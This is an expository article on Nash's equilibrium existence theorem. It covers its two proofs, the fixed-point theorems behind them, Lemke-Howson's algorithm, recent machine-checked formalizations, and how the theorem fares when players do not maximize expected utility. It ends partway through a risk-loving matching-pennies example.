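# Nash's existence theorem and what becomes of it when players do not maximize expected utility

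## What does Nash's theorem say?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which what each player gets depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In 1950, the American mathematician John Nash published his existence theorem, which establishes that every game with finitely many players and finitely many options has at least one such equilibrium, as long as the players may choose at random. The definition and the proof earned Nash a share of the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics.

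The proof relies on each player valuing a gamble at the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. People can value gambles in other ways, and under some of these a finite game may have no equilibrium.

### Matching pennies

Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines a finite game by its players, a finite list of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. If the players each move once, at the same time, the plan is just the move. In chess, a pure strategy for White specifies a move for every position that can arise, so chess counts as a finite game, though nobody could write out its strategies. The players choose independently, without communicating or making deals.

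In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each put down a covered coin with heads or tails up, then uncover the coins together. If the coins match, Even wins 1 and Odd loses 1. If they differ, Odd wins 1 and Even loses 1. Each cell below gives Even's payoff first.

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even plays tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

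A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others, meaning that it is optimal for the player given what the others do. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines this using the idea of "countering". One list of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself.

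Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of its four outcomes one player would gain 2 by turning their coin over. That player is Odd when the coins match and Even when they differ.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. The player might spin a wheel, for example, and play whatever comes up. Let Even play heads with probability *p* and Odd play heads with probability *q*. The coins then match with probability *m* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and Even faces a lottery (a probability distribution over payoffs) that gives +1 with probability *m* and −1 with probability 1 − *m*. Even's average payoff is 2*m* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), and Odd's is the negative of this.

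If *q* is one half, the second factor is zero, and Even averages 0 whatever *p* is. Every strategy of Even's is then a best reply, including half and half. By the same reasoning, Odd cannot improve on half and half when *p* is one half, so the two half-and-half strategies form an equilibrium.

There is no other equilibrium. If *q* were above one half, Even's only best reply would be heads, and Odd's only best reply to that is tails, which makes *q* zero. If *q* were below one half, Even would play tails and Odd would answer with heads, which makes *q* one. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that *p* must also be one half. The equilibrium is slightly strange because neither player has a positive reason to randomize in these proportions. Every strategy does equally well against the other player's. Each player's proportions are right because they leave the other player with nothing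 to exploit.

### The theorem and the minimax theorem before it

Matching pennies has an equilibrium once the players can use mixed strategies, and Nash proved that this holds in general. In 1951 he stated the theorem as "Every finite game has an equilibrium point." It applies to any finite number of players and any real payoffs, whether the players' interests clash or coincide. Let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be the payoff to player *i* when the players use the list *s* of mixed strategies. Then there is some list *s* for which no player *i* could raise *u*ᵢ by switching to another mixed strategy while the others keep theirs. The proof obtains this list as a fixed point of a suitable transformation, meaning a list that the transformation leaves unchanged.

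John von Neumann had proved a special case in 1928, for two players whose payoffs always add up to zero. In matching pennies, the best Even can guarantee with a pure strategy is −1, and the best Odd can do with one is hold Even to +1, which leaves a gap of 2. By playing heads and tails with equal probability, Even can guarantee an average of 0 whatever Odd does, and Odd can likewise hold Even's average to 0. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that mixed strategies close the gap in this way in every finite two-person zero-sum game.

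Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, works out a less symmetrical case, a penalty kick in which kicker and goalkeeper each pick right, middle or left. Out of ten kicks, the kicker scores 5 if both pick the same side, 9 if they pick opposite sides, 8 if exactly one picks the middle, and 3 if both do. With pure strategies, the kicker can guarantee 5 goals in ten and the keeper can hold the kicker to 8. If each goes right or left with probability 5/12 each and middle with probability 1/6, the two guarantees meet at about 7.17. It was far from obvious at the time that mixed strategies always make the guarantees meet in such games. The French mathematician Émile Borel, who had studied mixed strategies before von Neumann did, tried and failed to prove it and, Forgó writes, came to doubt that it was true.

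Von Neumann had set out to treat games with any number of players, but in 1928 he could prove nothing about optimal strategies for more than two, as Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Asking what you can secure against the worst the other player might do is sensible when that player wants exactly the opposite of what you want. It is much less sensible among five firms in a market, none of which is trying to ruin the rest. Nash's condition, that each strategy be a best reply to the others, makes sense in both settings. Nash noted that for two-person zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem.

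In a two-person zero-sum game, all equilibria give the players the same average payoffs, so the game has a single value. In other games, the payoffs can differ from one equilibrium to another. In one of Nash's examples, two players each have two strategies. Both get 1 if they make the same choice, and both lose 10 if they do not. This game has three equilibria: both choose the first strategy, both choose the second, or both toss a fair coin. If they toss coins, their choices differ half the time, and they average −4.5 each. All three are equilibria in the same sense, and nothing in Nash's theorem favors one over another.

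The other game is a prisoner's dilemma, and it has a single equilibrium. If both players choose their first strategy, each gets 1. If both choose their second, each loses 1. If they choose differently, whoever chose the second strategy takes 10 from the other. The second strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (10 instead of 1, or −1 instead of −10), so both players choose it and each loses 1, although each would have gained 1 if both had chosen the first.

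Knowing that an equilibrium exists also doesn't tell us what it is. Computer scientists place the problem of finding one in a class called PPAD. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes these as problems whose solutions must exist, by a parity or fixed-point argument, but for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

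*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) reports that with three players the exact problem is complete for a further class, FIXP, which deals with computing fixed points exactly. One reason for the difference is that the exact probabilities may be irrational numbers. In the simplified three-person poker game that Nash solved as an example, the first player should open on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

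### Where the averages come from

The rules of matching pennies determine what Even gets in each of four cases, such as heads against heads or heads against tails. They don't determine what a half chance of +1 and a half chance of −1 is worth to Even. The calculations above valued it at 0, the average, and Nash's proof uses averages in the same way for every game. Nash wrote in 1950 that for mixed strategies the payoff functions "are the expectations of the players", an expectation being a probability-weighted average. The 1951 paper states this more mathematically, saying that the payoff function has a *unique* extension to mixed strategies that is linear in the strategy of each player. Linear means that if a player mixes two strategies in some proportion, the payoff is the average of the two payoffs, weighted in that same proportion.

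The extension is unique only among linear ones. Many other functions agree with the rules of the game in the four pure cases and differ from (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) everywhere else. Choosing the linear one means assuming something about how players value gambles.

Von Neumann had made the same choice twice in 1928. According to Kjeldsen, he first replaced the chance events within a game, such as the deal of the cards, with expected values, arguing that probability theory fully justified this. Later he used expected values again for the players' own mixed strategies.

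The assumption that players maximize their average payoff still allows them to be cautious about money, because payoffs need not be sums of money. Nash remarks that they "should be in utility units", where utility is a number expressing how much an outcome is worth to the player. Someone whose utility for money is its square root gets a utility of 2 from a sure 4 dollars, but an average utility of only 1.5 from an even chance of 9 dollars or nothing. This person takes the sure 4 dollars, although the gamble is worth 4.50 dollars on average. In 1944, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern justified averaging utilities by showing that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing average utility. Independence is the most contested of these axioms.

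Expected utility does not capture every attitude to risk, so a more general notion is useful. A valuation is a rule that gives each lottery a number, which the player tries to maximize. Expected utility is the valuation that averages the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, allow any function from lotteries to numbers and list several that a person might plausibly have. One player wants the best chance of a payoff above some threshold, such as the price of a life-saving operation. Another maximizes the amount they are at least 95 percent sure of getting. A third considers only the average of the best and worst possible payoffs. The threshold player is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is 1 for every payoff above the threshold and 0 for every other payoff, but the other two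 are not expected-utility maximizers.

The best-known alternative is mean minus variance. The variance of a lottery is the average squared distance of its payoffs from their mean, so this player likes a high average and dislikes spread. The idea comes from investment theory, where analysts usually multiply the variance by a constant that reflects how much the investor minds risk. In *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, Mavronicolas and Monien (2015) study players who instead minimize their expected cost plus a multiple of its variance, a formula that actuaries use to set insurance premiums.

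Suppose that Even values lotteries by mean minus variance. The mean is 2*m* − 1 as before, the variance is 4*m*(1 − *m*), and the difference comes to 4*m*² − 2*m* − 1. At *m* = 1 this is +1 and at *m* = 0 it is −1, so the four pure cases are just as they were. In between, things change a good deal. At *m* = ½ the value is −1, and Even is indifferent between an even bet and losing for certain. No assignment of utilities can reproduce that, because anyone who averages utilities and prefers winning to losing must put some worth on a chance of winning. At *m* = ¼ the value falls to −1.25, so Even would rather lose outright than have one chance in four of winning, which is hard to defend as caution. (With half the weight on the variance, or less, this last oddity disappears from the game.)

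Matching pennies still has its equilibrium. If Odd plays heads and tails with equal probability, the coins match with probability one half whatever Even does. All of Even's strategies then lead to the same lottery, so Even has no reason to prefer one of them, however Even values lotteries. The same is true for Odd when Even plays this way. But the equilibrium survives only because the payoffs balance exactly. Fiat and Papadimitriou discuss a two-by-two game of the economist Vincent Crawford in which changing one number leaves players who maximize mean minus variance with no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

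So Nash's theorem does not hold for every valuation, but it does not need exact averaging either. An early hint of this was von Neumann's 1928 proof, which, as Kjeldsen points out, covers far more than expected values. It works for any continuous payoff function under which a mixture of two strategies is never worse, for the player who mixes, than the worse of the two. The problem is to determine for which valuations every finite game still has an equilibrium.

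## How is the theorem proved?

Nash proved the theorem twice, in 1950 and 1951. Both proofs treat a list of mixed strategies, one for each player, as a point in a space, and define a transformation of that space whose fixed points are the equilibria. A theorem from topology then guarantees that a fixed point exists. The 1950 proof maps each list to the best replies against it, while the 1951 proof moves each list part of the way towards strategies that do better.

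For matching pennies, the space of mixed-strategy pairs is a square. The point (*p*, *q*) gives the probabilities with which Even and Odd play heads, and the four corners are the pairs of pure strategies. A player with three pure strategies has a triangle of mixed strategies, and a player with four has a tetrahedron. Mathematicians call every shape in this series a simplex. In any game, a point in the space consists of one point from each player's simplex.

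### The 1950 proof

For any list *s*, choosing one best reply to *s* for each player gives a list that, in Nash's terms, counters *s*. Many lists may counter *s*. The best-reply correspondence assigns to each *s* the set of all lists that counter it. (A correspondence is like a function, except that its value at each point is a set.) An equilibrium is a list that belongs to the set assigned to it.

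If both players in matching pennies play heads with probability ¾, Even's only best reply is heads and Odd's is tails, so the set of best replies to (¾, ¾) is the single corner (1, 0). At (½, ¾), Even's only best reply is still heads, but Odd does equally well with heads or tails, so the set is the whole edge of the square where *p* = 1. At (½, ½), each player does equally well with any strategy, so the set is the entire square. It contains (½, ½), which is therefore an equilibrium.

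The proof requires each of these sets to be nonempty and convex. They are nonempty because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it cannot beat the best pure strategy, and one of finitely many pure strategies must be best. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. These sets are convex because the payoff is linear, so if two replies both earn the highest possible payoff, every mixture of them does too.

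Finally, the correspondence has a closed graph. This means that if the lists P₁, P₂, … approach a list P, the lists Q₁, Q₂, … approach a list Q, and each Qₖ counters Pₖ, then Q counters P. For every k, each player's strategy in Qₖ does at least as well against Pₖ as any alternative would. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so the same is true of Q against P.

The Japanese mathematician Shizuo Kakutani published a theorem in 1941 that a correspondence of this kind must have a fixed point, and this completes the proof. The argument takes up less than a page. Nash thanked the mathematician David Gale for suggesting that he use Kakutani's theorem to simplify it.

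### The fixed-point theorems and their hypotheses

Kakutani's theorem extends one by L. E. J. Brouwer. Let *K* be a non-empty, compact and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, where compact means bounded and containing its own boundary. Brouwer's theorem is that every continuous function from *K* to itself has a fixed point.

Kakutani's theorem concerns the same kind of set *K* and a correspondence that assigns to each point of *K* a non-empty, convex subset of *K*. If the correspondence has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own assigned set. *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, a problem statement written for the proof-checking program Lean, replaces the closed-graph condition with upper hemicontinuity and closed values. The two versions are equivalent when *K* is compact. According to San José State University, Kakutani stated the theorem for a simplex and defined continuity by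 sequences, much as Nash did.

When *K* is the interval from 0 to 1, Brouwer's theorem is easy to see. The function's graph starts on or above the diagonal, because its value at 0 is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because its value at 1 is at most 1. Since the graph is continuous, it must meet the diagonal, and where it does, the function's value equals its argument.

Compactness matters even in one dimension. The function *x* + 1 moves every point of the whole number line, which is unbounded. The function (*x* + 1)/2 moves every point of the interval from 0 to 1 with the endpoint 1 left out. It sends each point halfway towards 1, and its only fixed point is 1, which is not in the interval.

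The set *K* must also be convex. A circle is compact but not convex, and a quarter turn about its center moves every point of it. Matching pennies restricted to pure strategies has no equilibrium for a similar reason. The four pairs of pure strategies are the corners of a square, and they form a compact set that isn't convex. The best-reply rule takes (heads, heads) to (heads, tails), then to (tails, tails), then to (tails, heads), and then back to (heads, heads), so it leaves no corner fixed. Allowing mixed strategies adds the rest of the square, which makes the set convex.

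Matching pennies also shows why the values must be convex and the graph closed. Suppose Odd plays heads with probability *q*, Even plays a best reply to that, and Odd then plays a best reply to Even. As before, Odd's new probability of heads is 1 if *q* is below ½ and 0 if it is above. If *q* is exactly ½, any strategy is a best reply for Even, so Odd's new probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The only fixed point is ½.

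Now suppose that players may reply only with pure strategies. The result at *q* = ½ then consists of the two values 0 and 1. The graph is still closed, but this set is not convex, and there is no fixed point. Suppose instead that Even settles every tie by playing tails. The result at ½ is then 1 alone, which is convex. But points just above ½ still go to 0, so the graph is missing the limit point (½, 0) and is no longer closed, and again there is no fixed point.

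Brouwer's theorem follows from Kakutani's because a continuous function is a correspondence whose values are single points. Kakutani's theorem can in turn be derived from Brouwer's by approximating the correspondence with continuous functions, as the notes to Lean's problem statement outline. In the example just given, a steep line that falls from 1 at *q* = ½ to 0 at *q* = ½ + ε can replace the vertical jump at ½. The resulting function is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies. Its fixed point is (½ + ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 0.545 when ε is 0.1 and about 0.505 when ε is 0.01, and approaches ½ as ε shrinks. In general, some sequence of the approximating functions' fixed points converges by compactness, and the limit is a fixed point of the original correspondence because its graph is closed.

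The two theorems are therefore equally strong. *Hartman-Stampacchia theorem, Gale-Nikaido-Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems* (2026) places both in a longer cycle of equivalent results, including a lemma that economists use to prove that markets have equilibrium prices.

### The 1951 proof

Nash called his second proof "a considerable improvement over that earlier version". It uses an ordinary function, so Brouwer's theorem is enough.

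Take a list *s*, and let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be player *i*'s current payoff. For each of the player's pure strategies *a*, work out what player *i* would get by switching to *a* while the others keep to *s*. The gain of *a* is

*g*ᵢₐ(*s*) = max(0, payoff from switching to *a* − *u*ᵢ(*s*)).

A pure strategy that would do no better than the current mixture has a gain of zero. The map adds each gain to the probability of the strategy it belongs to, and then divides by the new total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If *c*ₐ is the current probability of *a* and *G* is the sum of the player's gains, the new probability is

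*c*′ₐ = (*c*ₐ + *g*ᵢₐ) / (1 + *G*).

The map changes all players' strategies at the same time. It is continuous, since it uses only sums, products, maxima and division by a number that is at least 1. By Brouwer's theorem, it therefore has a fixed point.

It remains to show that the fixed points are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium, no pure strategy does better than the player's current strategy, so all gains are zero and the map leaves every player's strategy unchanged.

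For the converse, suppose that the map leaves *s* unchanged. Player *i*'s payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies that *i* plays with positive probability, so at least one of these strategies, which Nash calls "least profitable", pays no more than the average. Its gain is zero, so the map sends its probability *c* to *c*/(1 + *G*). Since this probability is unchanged and *c* is positive, *G* must be zero. Gains are never negative, so all of player *i*'s gains are zero, and *i* cannot gain by switching to a pure strategy. Switching to a mixed strategy would not help either, because its payoff is an average of the pure strategies' payoffs. The same holds for every player, so *s* is an equilibrium.

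The argument would fail for a strategy that the player never uses. If that strategy's own gain were zero, its probability would stay at zero whatever *G* was, so we could infer nothing about *G* from the map leaving it unchanged.

Nash proved a second theorem with the same map. A symmetry of a game is a relabeling of players and strategies that leaves the payoffs unchanged. In matching pennies, exchanging heads and tails for both players is a symmetry. Nash's map depends only on the payoffs, so it takes lists that are unchanged by all the symmetries to lists of the same kind. These lists form a compact and convex set, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point among them. Every finite game therefore has an equilibrium that is unchanged by all its symmetries. In matching pennies, the only such list has both players choosing heads and tails with equal probability, so this must be an equilibrium.

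### What happens if the map is repeated

Let both players in matching pennies play heads with probability ¾. Even's payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = ½ × ½ = 0.25. Always playing heads would earn Even 0.5, a gain of 0.25. Always playing tails would earn −0.5, so the gain for tails is zero. Even's new probability of heads is (0.75 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.8.

Odd's payoff is −0.25. Tails would earn 0.5, a gain of 0.75, and heads offers no gain. Odd's new probability of heads is therefore 0.75/1.75 = 3/7, or about 0.429. Even's probability of heads has moved a little further from ½, and Odd's has gone past ½.

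Applying the map eight times gives the following probabilities of heads.

| Step | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.259 | 0.599 |
| 6 | 0.427 | 0.710 |
| 7 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| 8 | 0.716 | 0.550 |

The point circles the equilibrium without reaching it. When *x* = *p* − ½ and *y* = *q* − ½ are both small, the map takes (*x*, *y*) to approximately (*x* + *y*, *y* − *x*). This turns the point through an eighth of a circle and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by √2, about 1.41, so players who start very near the equilibrium move away from it. Farther out, the terms left out of this approximation stop the spiral from growing. Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, reports that play ends up in a cycle of eight points.

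When Hofbauer shortens the steps by multiplying all the gains by a small number *h*, play settles on a closed loop around the equilibrium, and the size of the loop shrinks in proportion to *h*. Play in this game reaches the equilibrium itself only in the limit of continuous movement. The mathematician George Brown and von Neumann had studied the limiting equation in 1950.

In Nash's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, repeating the map works. The second strategy always has a payoff 9 higher than the first, so the map changes the probability *z* of using the first strategy to *z*/(1 + 9*z*). Players who start with the first strategy for certain use it with probability 1/10 after one step, 1/19 after two and 1/28 after three. They get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium but never reach it. In *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) showed that for two players with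 two strategies each, the map behaves in one of three ways, illustrated by the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and the game of chicken.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found a version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. For this game, no continuous rule that determines the players' next strategies from their current ones alone converges to exactly the set of equilibria.

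This barrier is weaker than it seems. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the result depends on a strict definition of convergence and on coincidences among the payoffs that almost no game has. Without these, a trivial rule works: pick one equilibrium and have every player move straight toward it. But someone must already know where the equilibrium is. Even a single step of this rule gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so computing the step is about as hard as solving the game. They conjecture that no rule that reaches an equilibrium in every game has steps that are easy to compute, unless the problems in PPAD are easy.

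### Why the proof gives no quick method

Neither of Nash's proofs locates an equilibrium. Both use a fixed-point theorem to show that one exists, so the main step is proving that theorem. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, derive Brouwer's theorem from a fact about labeled triangles that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928. The two-dimensional case contains the main idea.

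Each point of a triangle can be described by three nonnegative coordinates, numbered 0, 1 and 2, that add up to 1. Let *f* be a continuous function from the triangle to itself. Cut the triangle into many small ones, and label each of their corners with the number of a coordinate that is positive there and that *f* does not increase. Such a coordinate exists because if *f* increased every positive coordinate, the sum would exceed 1. The three corners of the big triangle have the labels 0, 1 and 2, and a point on one of its sides can have only the labels of that side's two ends.

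Sperner's lemma is that an odd number of the small triangles, and so at least one, have all three labels. To see this, think of the small triangles as rooms, and of every edge with one end labeled 0 and the other labeled 1 as a door. A room with all three labels has one door, a room with only the labels 0 and 1 has two, and any other room has none. Doors to the outside lie only on the side from corner 0 to corner 1. The label changes an odd number of times along that side, so the number of outside doors is odd.

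If you enter through one of these doors and keep going through each new door you come to, you can't revisit a room, because no room has a third door. Your walk ends either in a room with all three labels or back outside through another door. Each walk that leads back outside connects two of the outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, an odd number of walks must end in a room with all three labels. Any other rooms with all three labels are joined in pairs by walks that stay inside, so the total number of such rooms is odd.

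The corners of such a room are three points close together, and each coordinate fails to increase at one of them. If we cut the triangle more and more finely, compactness guarantees that some sequence of these rooms converges to a single point *z*. By continuity, no coordinate of *z* increases under *f*. Since the coordinates add up to 1 before and after, none can decrease either, so *z* is a fixed point. For a game, the space is a product of simplexes rather than a single simplex. Jiang and Leyton-Brown handle this by continuously stretching one shape into the other, as one could stretch a square into a triangle.

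A computer could follow the walk, but the number of rooms can be enormous. If two players have ten strategies each, the space has 18 dimensions, and cutting each dimension into 100 parts gives 10³⁶ pieces. The last room gives only a point that *f* barely moves, and this point can be far from any true fixed point. The final step of the proof is not a procedure, because compactness guarantees that a convergent sequence exists but gives no way to find the rooms in it.

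### Lemke and Howson's path

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published a proof for two players that uses neither a fixed-point theorem nor a limit. The proof is also an algorithm that reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps.

A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each pure strategy of each player is either unused or a best reply. Lemke and Howson let one chosen pure strategy violate this condition while all the others satisfy it, then adjust one player's mixture at a time until the chosen strategy satisfies it too.

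In matching pennies, let Even's heads be the exception, and start with Even playing heads for certain.

1. Odd's best reply to heads is tails, so Odd plays tails.
2. Even's best reply to tails is tails, so bring tails into Even's mixture. Increase its probability until heads becomes as good for Odd as tails, which happens at ½.
3. Odd may now use heads. Increase its probability until heads becomes as good for Even as tails, which again happens at ½.

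Even's heads is now a best reply, nothing breaks the rule any longer, and both players are at half and half.

In general, each step brings one pure strategy into a mixture and continues until either another one drops out or a new best reply appears, and whichever happens determines the next step. As in the walk through the rooms, there is only one way forward and one way back at every stage, so the path can't revisit a place. Since there are finitely many places, the path must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. This reasoning assumes that the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy that uses *k* pure strategies has more than *k* pure best replies. Other games need a rule for breaking ties.

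The same pairing of endpoints shows that a nondegenerate two-player game has an odd number of equilibria. Matching pennies has one, and Nash's coordination game has three. Each step involves solving linear equations, so if the payoffs are fractions, the equilibrium probabilities are too. No method of this kind works for three-player games in general, because even when the payoffs are fractions, the only equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, as in Nash's poker game.

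Lemke and Howson's algorithm takes finitely many steps and is usually fast in practice, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel later constructed games in which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

### Machine-checked proofs

Since 2025, mathematicians and AI systems have written proofs of Nash's theorem that a computer can check line by line. The first was written in Lean. *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)* (Morrison, 2025) opened a discussion of it on September 25, 2025, and *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) described the finished work in July 2026. The proof starts from a theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf that, like Sperner's lemma, is proved by counting rooms and doors. It then derives Brouwer's theorem, first for a simplex and then for products of simplexes, and finishes with Nash's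 1951 map. Of the proof's 4,768 lines, 2,600 are in the file on Scarf's theorem and 584 are in the file on games.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a proof for another checker, Isabelle, in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* on May 7. They used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool, to help with the proof engineering. The proof also uses Brouwer's theorem, which was already in Isabelle's library. According to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Mixed_Nash_Equilibrium*, this version gives all players the same finite set of pure strategies. This loses little generality, since one can give a player with fewer strategies some duplicates.

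Later that month AI systems proved the theorem too. Lean's challenge problem *Nash equilibrium existence theorem* lists ByteDance's Seed Prover as the first to solve it, on May 25, 2026, followed within days by Aleph Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle. The problem's notes say that no earlier formalization had been found in any major proof assistant, although both the Lean and the Isabelle proofs already existed. The notes also swap the dates of Nash's two proofs, placing the one that uses a map in 1950 and the one that uses Kakutani's theorem in 1951, a mistake that is easy to find elsewhere.

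The closest early result in Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, dates from 2006. It is a proof of a different theorem, Harold Kuhn's, about games in which players take turns and can see all earlier moves. These games have equilibria in pure strategies, so the proof needs no fixed-point theorem.

A formal proof must include every step, so it shows where Nash's argument uses averages. Lyu and Li prove as a separate lemma that a player's payoff is linear in that player's own mixed strategy. A fixed point of the map directly shows only that no pure strategy would be an improvement, and they need the lemma to conclude that no mixed strategy would be either.

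## What does expected utility do in the proof?

Lyu and Li's lemma about linear payoffs holds because players maximize expected utility. Nash used linearity at several points, but most of those steps need only a weaker condition. His 1950 proof also works for many players who do not maximize expected utility, and his 1951 proof works for fewer.

### From four axioms to a linear valuation

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern a player's preferences between lotteries. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, lists four in their modern form:

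- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the player prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a player who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: a very small change in the probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.
- Independence: for any lotteries A, B and C and any positive probability *p*, the player likes A at least as much as B exactly when they like "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability *p*, otherwise C".

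Completeness, transitivity and continuity guarantee that some continuous valuation represents the player's preferences. Mean minus variance satisfies all three axioms but violates independence. In matching pennies, it makes Even indifferent between a fifty-fifty bet and a sure loss. Even prefers a sure win to a sure loss, so independence would require Even to keep that preference when each is mixed half and half with a sure loss. Those mixtures are the fifty-fifty bet and the sure loss, so Even would have to prefer the bet.

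To see why independence makes the valuation linear, let B be the best possible outcome and W the worst. By continuity, every lottery L is as good as some lottery that yields B with probability *v*(L) and W otherwise. The number *v*(L) can serve as the valuation, since a higher chance of B is better. If we mix L and M, with probability *t* on L, then by independence we can replace each with its equivalent in terms of B and W, and the mixture stays equally good. The mixture then gives B with probability *t* × *v*(L) + (1 − *t*) × *v*(M), so this is its value, and *v* is linear.

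Suppose a player's utility for money is its square root, the best outcome is 9 dollars and the worst is nothing. A sure 4 dollars is as good as a 2/3 chance of 9 dollars, since both have an expected utility of 2. An even chance of 4 or 9 dollars is therefore as good as a 5/6 chance of 9 dollars, since ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6.

Because expected utility is linear in a lottery's probabilities, it is also linear in a player's own strategy. When a player mixes two strategies, the resulting lottery is the same mixture of the two lotteries that the strategies yield. This fact about mixing is a law of probability and, as Crawford notes, holds with or without the independence axiom.

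Few economists had calculated expected utilities before von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. The two knew that using mathematical expectation was a choice, and remarked that one might ask which other concepts could replace it.

### What linearity supplies

When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player gets some payoff *v*ₐ from each pure strategy *a*. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a mixed strategy that uses each *a* with probability *c*ₐ has the payoff Σ *c*ₐ*v*ₐ. Nash relies on four consequences of this.

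Some pure strategy is always a best reply, which is why the 1951 map need only look at switches to pure strategies.

Every pure strategy that a best reply plays with positive probability is itself a best reply. If one of them had an expected payoff below the maximum, it would lower the average, and the player would do better to drop it. Lemke and Howson's algorithm uses this fact to recognize an equilibrium.

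The set of best replies is convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

Finally, because a player's current payoff is an average of the payoffs to the pure strategies in the support, at least one of those strategies has a payoff no higher than that average. This is the "least profitable" strategy of the 1951 proof.

### The 1950 proof needs only quasi-concavity

A valuation is quasi-concave if a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two. Every linear valuation is quasi-concave, and so are many nonlinear ones. A finite game has an equilibrium if every player's valuation is continuous and quasi-concave, and the 1950 proof needs only one change to show this.

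When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's valuation is a continuous function on the simplex of their own mixed strategies. The simplex is compact, so the function reaches a maximum *M* and the set of best replies is not empty. If two strategies both reach *M*, any mixture of them is worth at least *M* by quasi-concavity. Nothing is worth more than *M*, so the mixture is also a best reply, and the set is convex. The best-reply correspondence has a closed graph as before, because that step used only continuity. Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point.

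Gérard Debreu proved a theorem in 1952 that includes Nash's as a special case. As Dasgupta and Maskin explain in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, it applies when each player chooses from a compact, convex set and has a payoff that is continuous in everyone's choices and quasi-concave in the player's own. Finite games fit this framework if we treat each mixed strategy as a single choice. Nash's setting meets the conditions automatically, because the mixed strategies form a simplex and expected payoffs are linear in each player's mixed strategy.

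Debreu also let a player's options depend on what the others do, as a shopper's budget depends on prices and wages. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used Debreu's theorem to prove that a competitive economy has prices at which supply equals demand in every market. In *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu, reprinted 2013), Debreu lists that result as one of the theorem's uses. He includes Nash's theorem and the solution of two-person zero-sum games among its special cases.

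Glicksberg's *A further generalization of the Kakutani fixed theorem* (1952) and work by Ky Fan in the same year extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. The extended theorem covers games in which players choose from a continuum of pure strategies, such as any price between 0 and 100, as long as payoffs are continuous.

A variant of matching pennies shows what remains of Nash's four facts under quasi-concavity. In this variant, Even can also pass, in which case Odd pays Even 0.5. Odd maximizes the average payoff, while Even enjoys risk and values a lottery at its mean plus half its variance.

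If Odd plays heads and tails with equal probability, showing a coin gives Even +1 or −1 with equal chances. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so this is worth 0.5 to Even. Passing gives 0.5 for certain and is also worth 0.5. But if Even passes half the time and shows a coin the other half, the mean is 0.25 and the variance 0.5625, and the mixture is worth about 0.53. In general, if Even shows a coin with probability *t*, the value is

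0.5 + *t*(1 − *t*)/8,

which is highest at *t* = ½.

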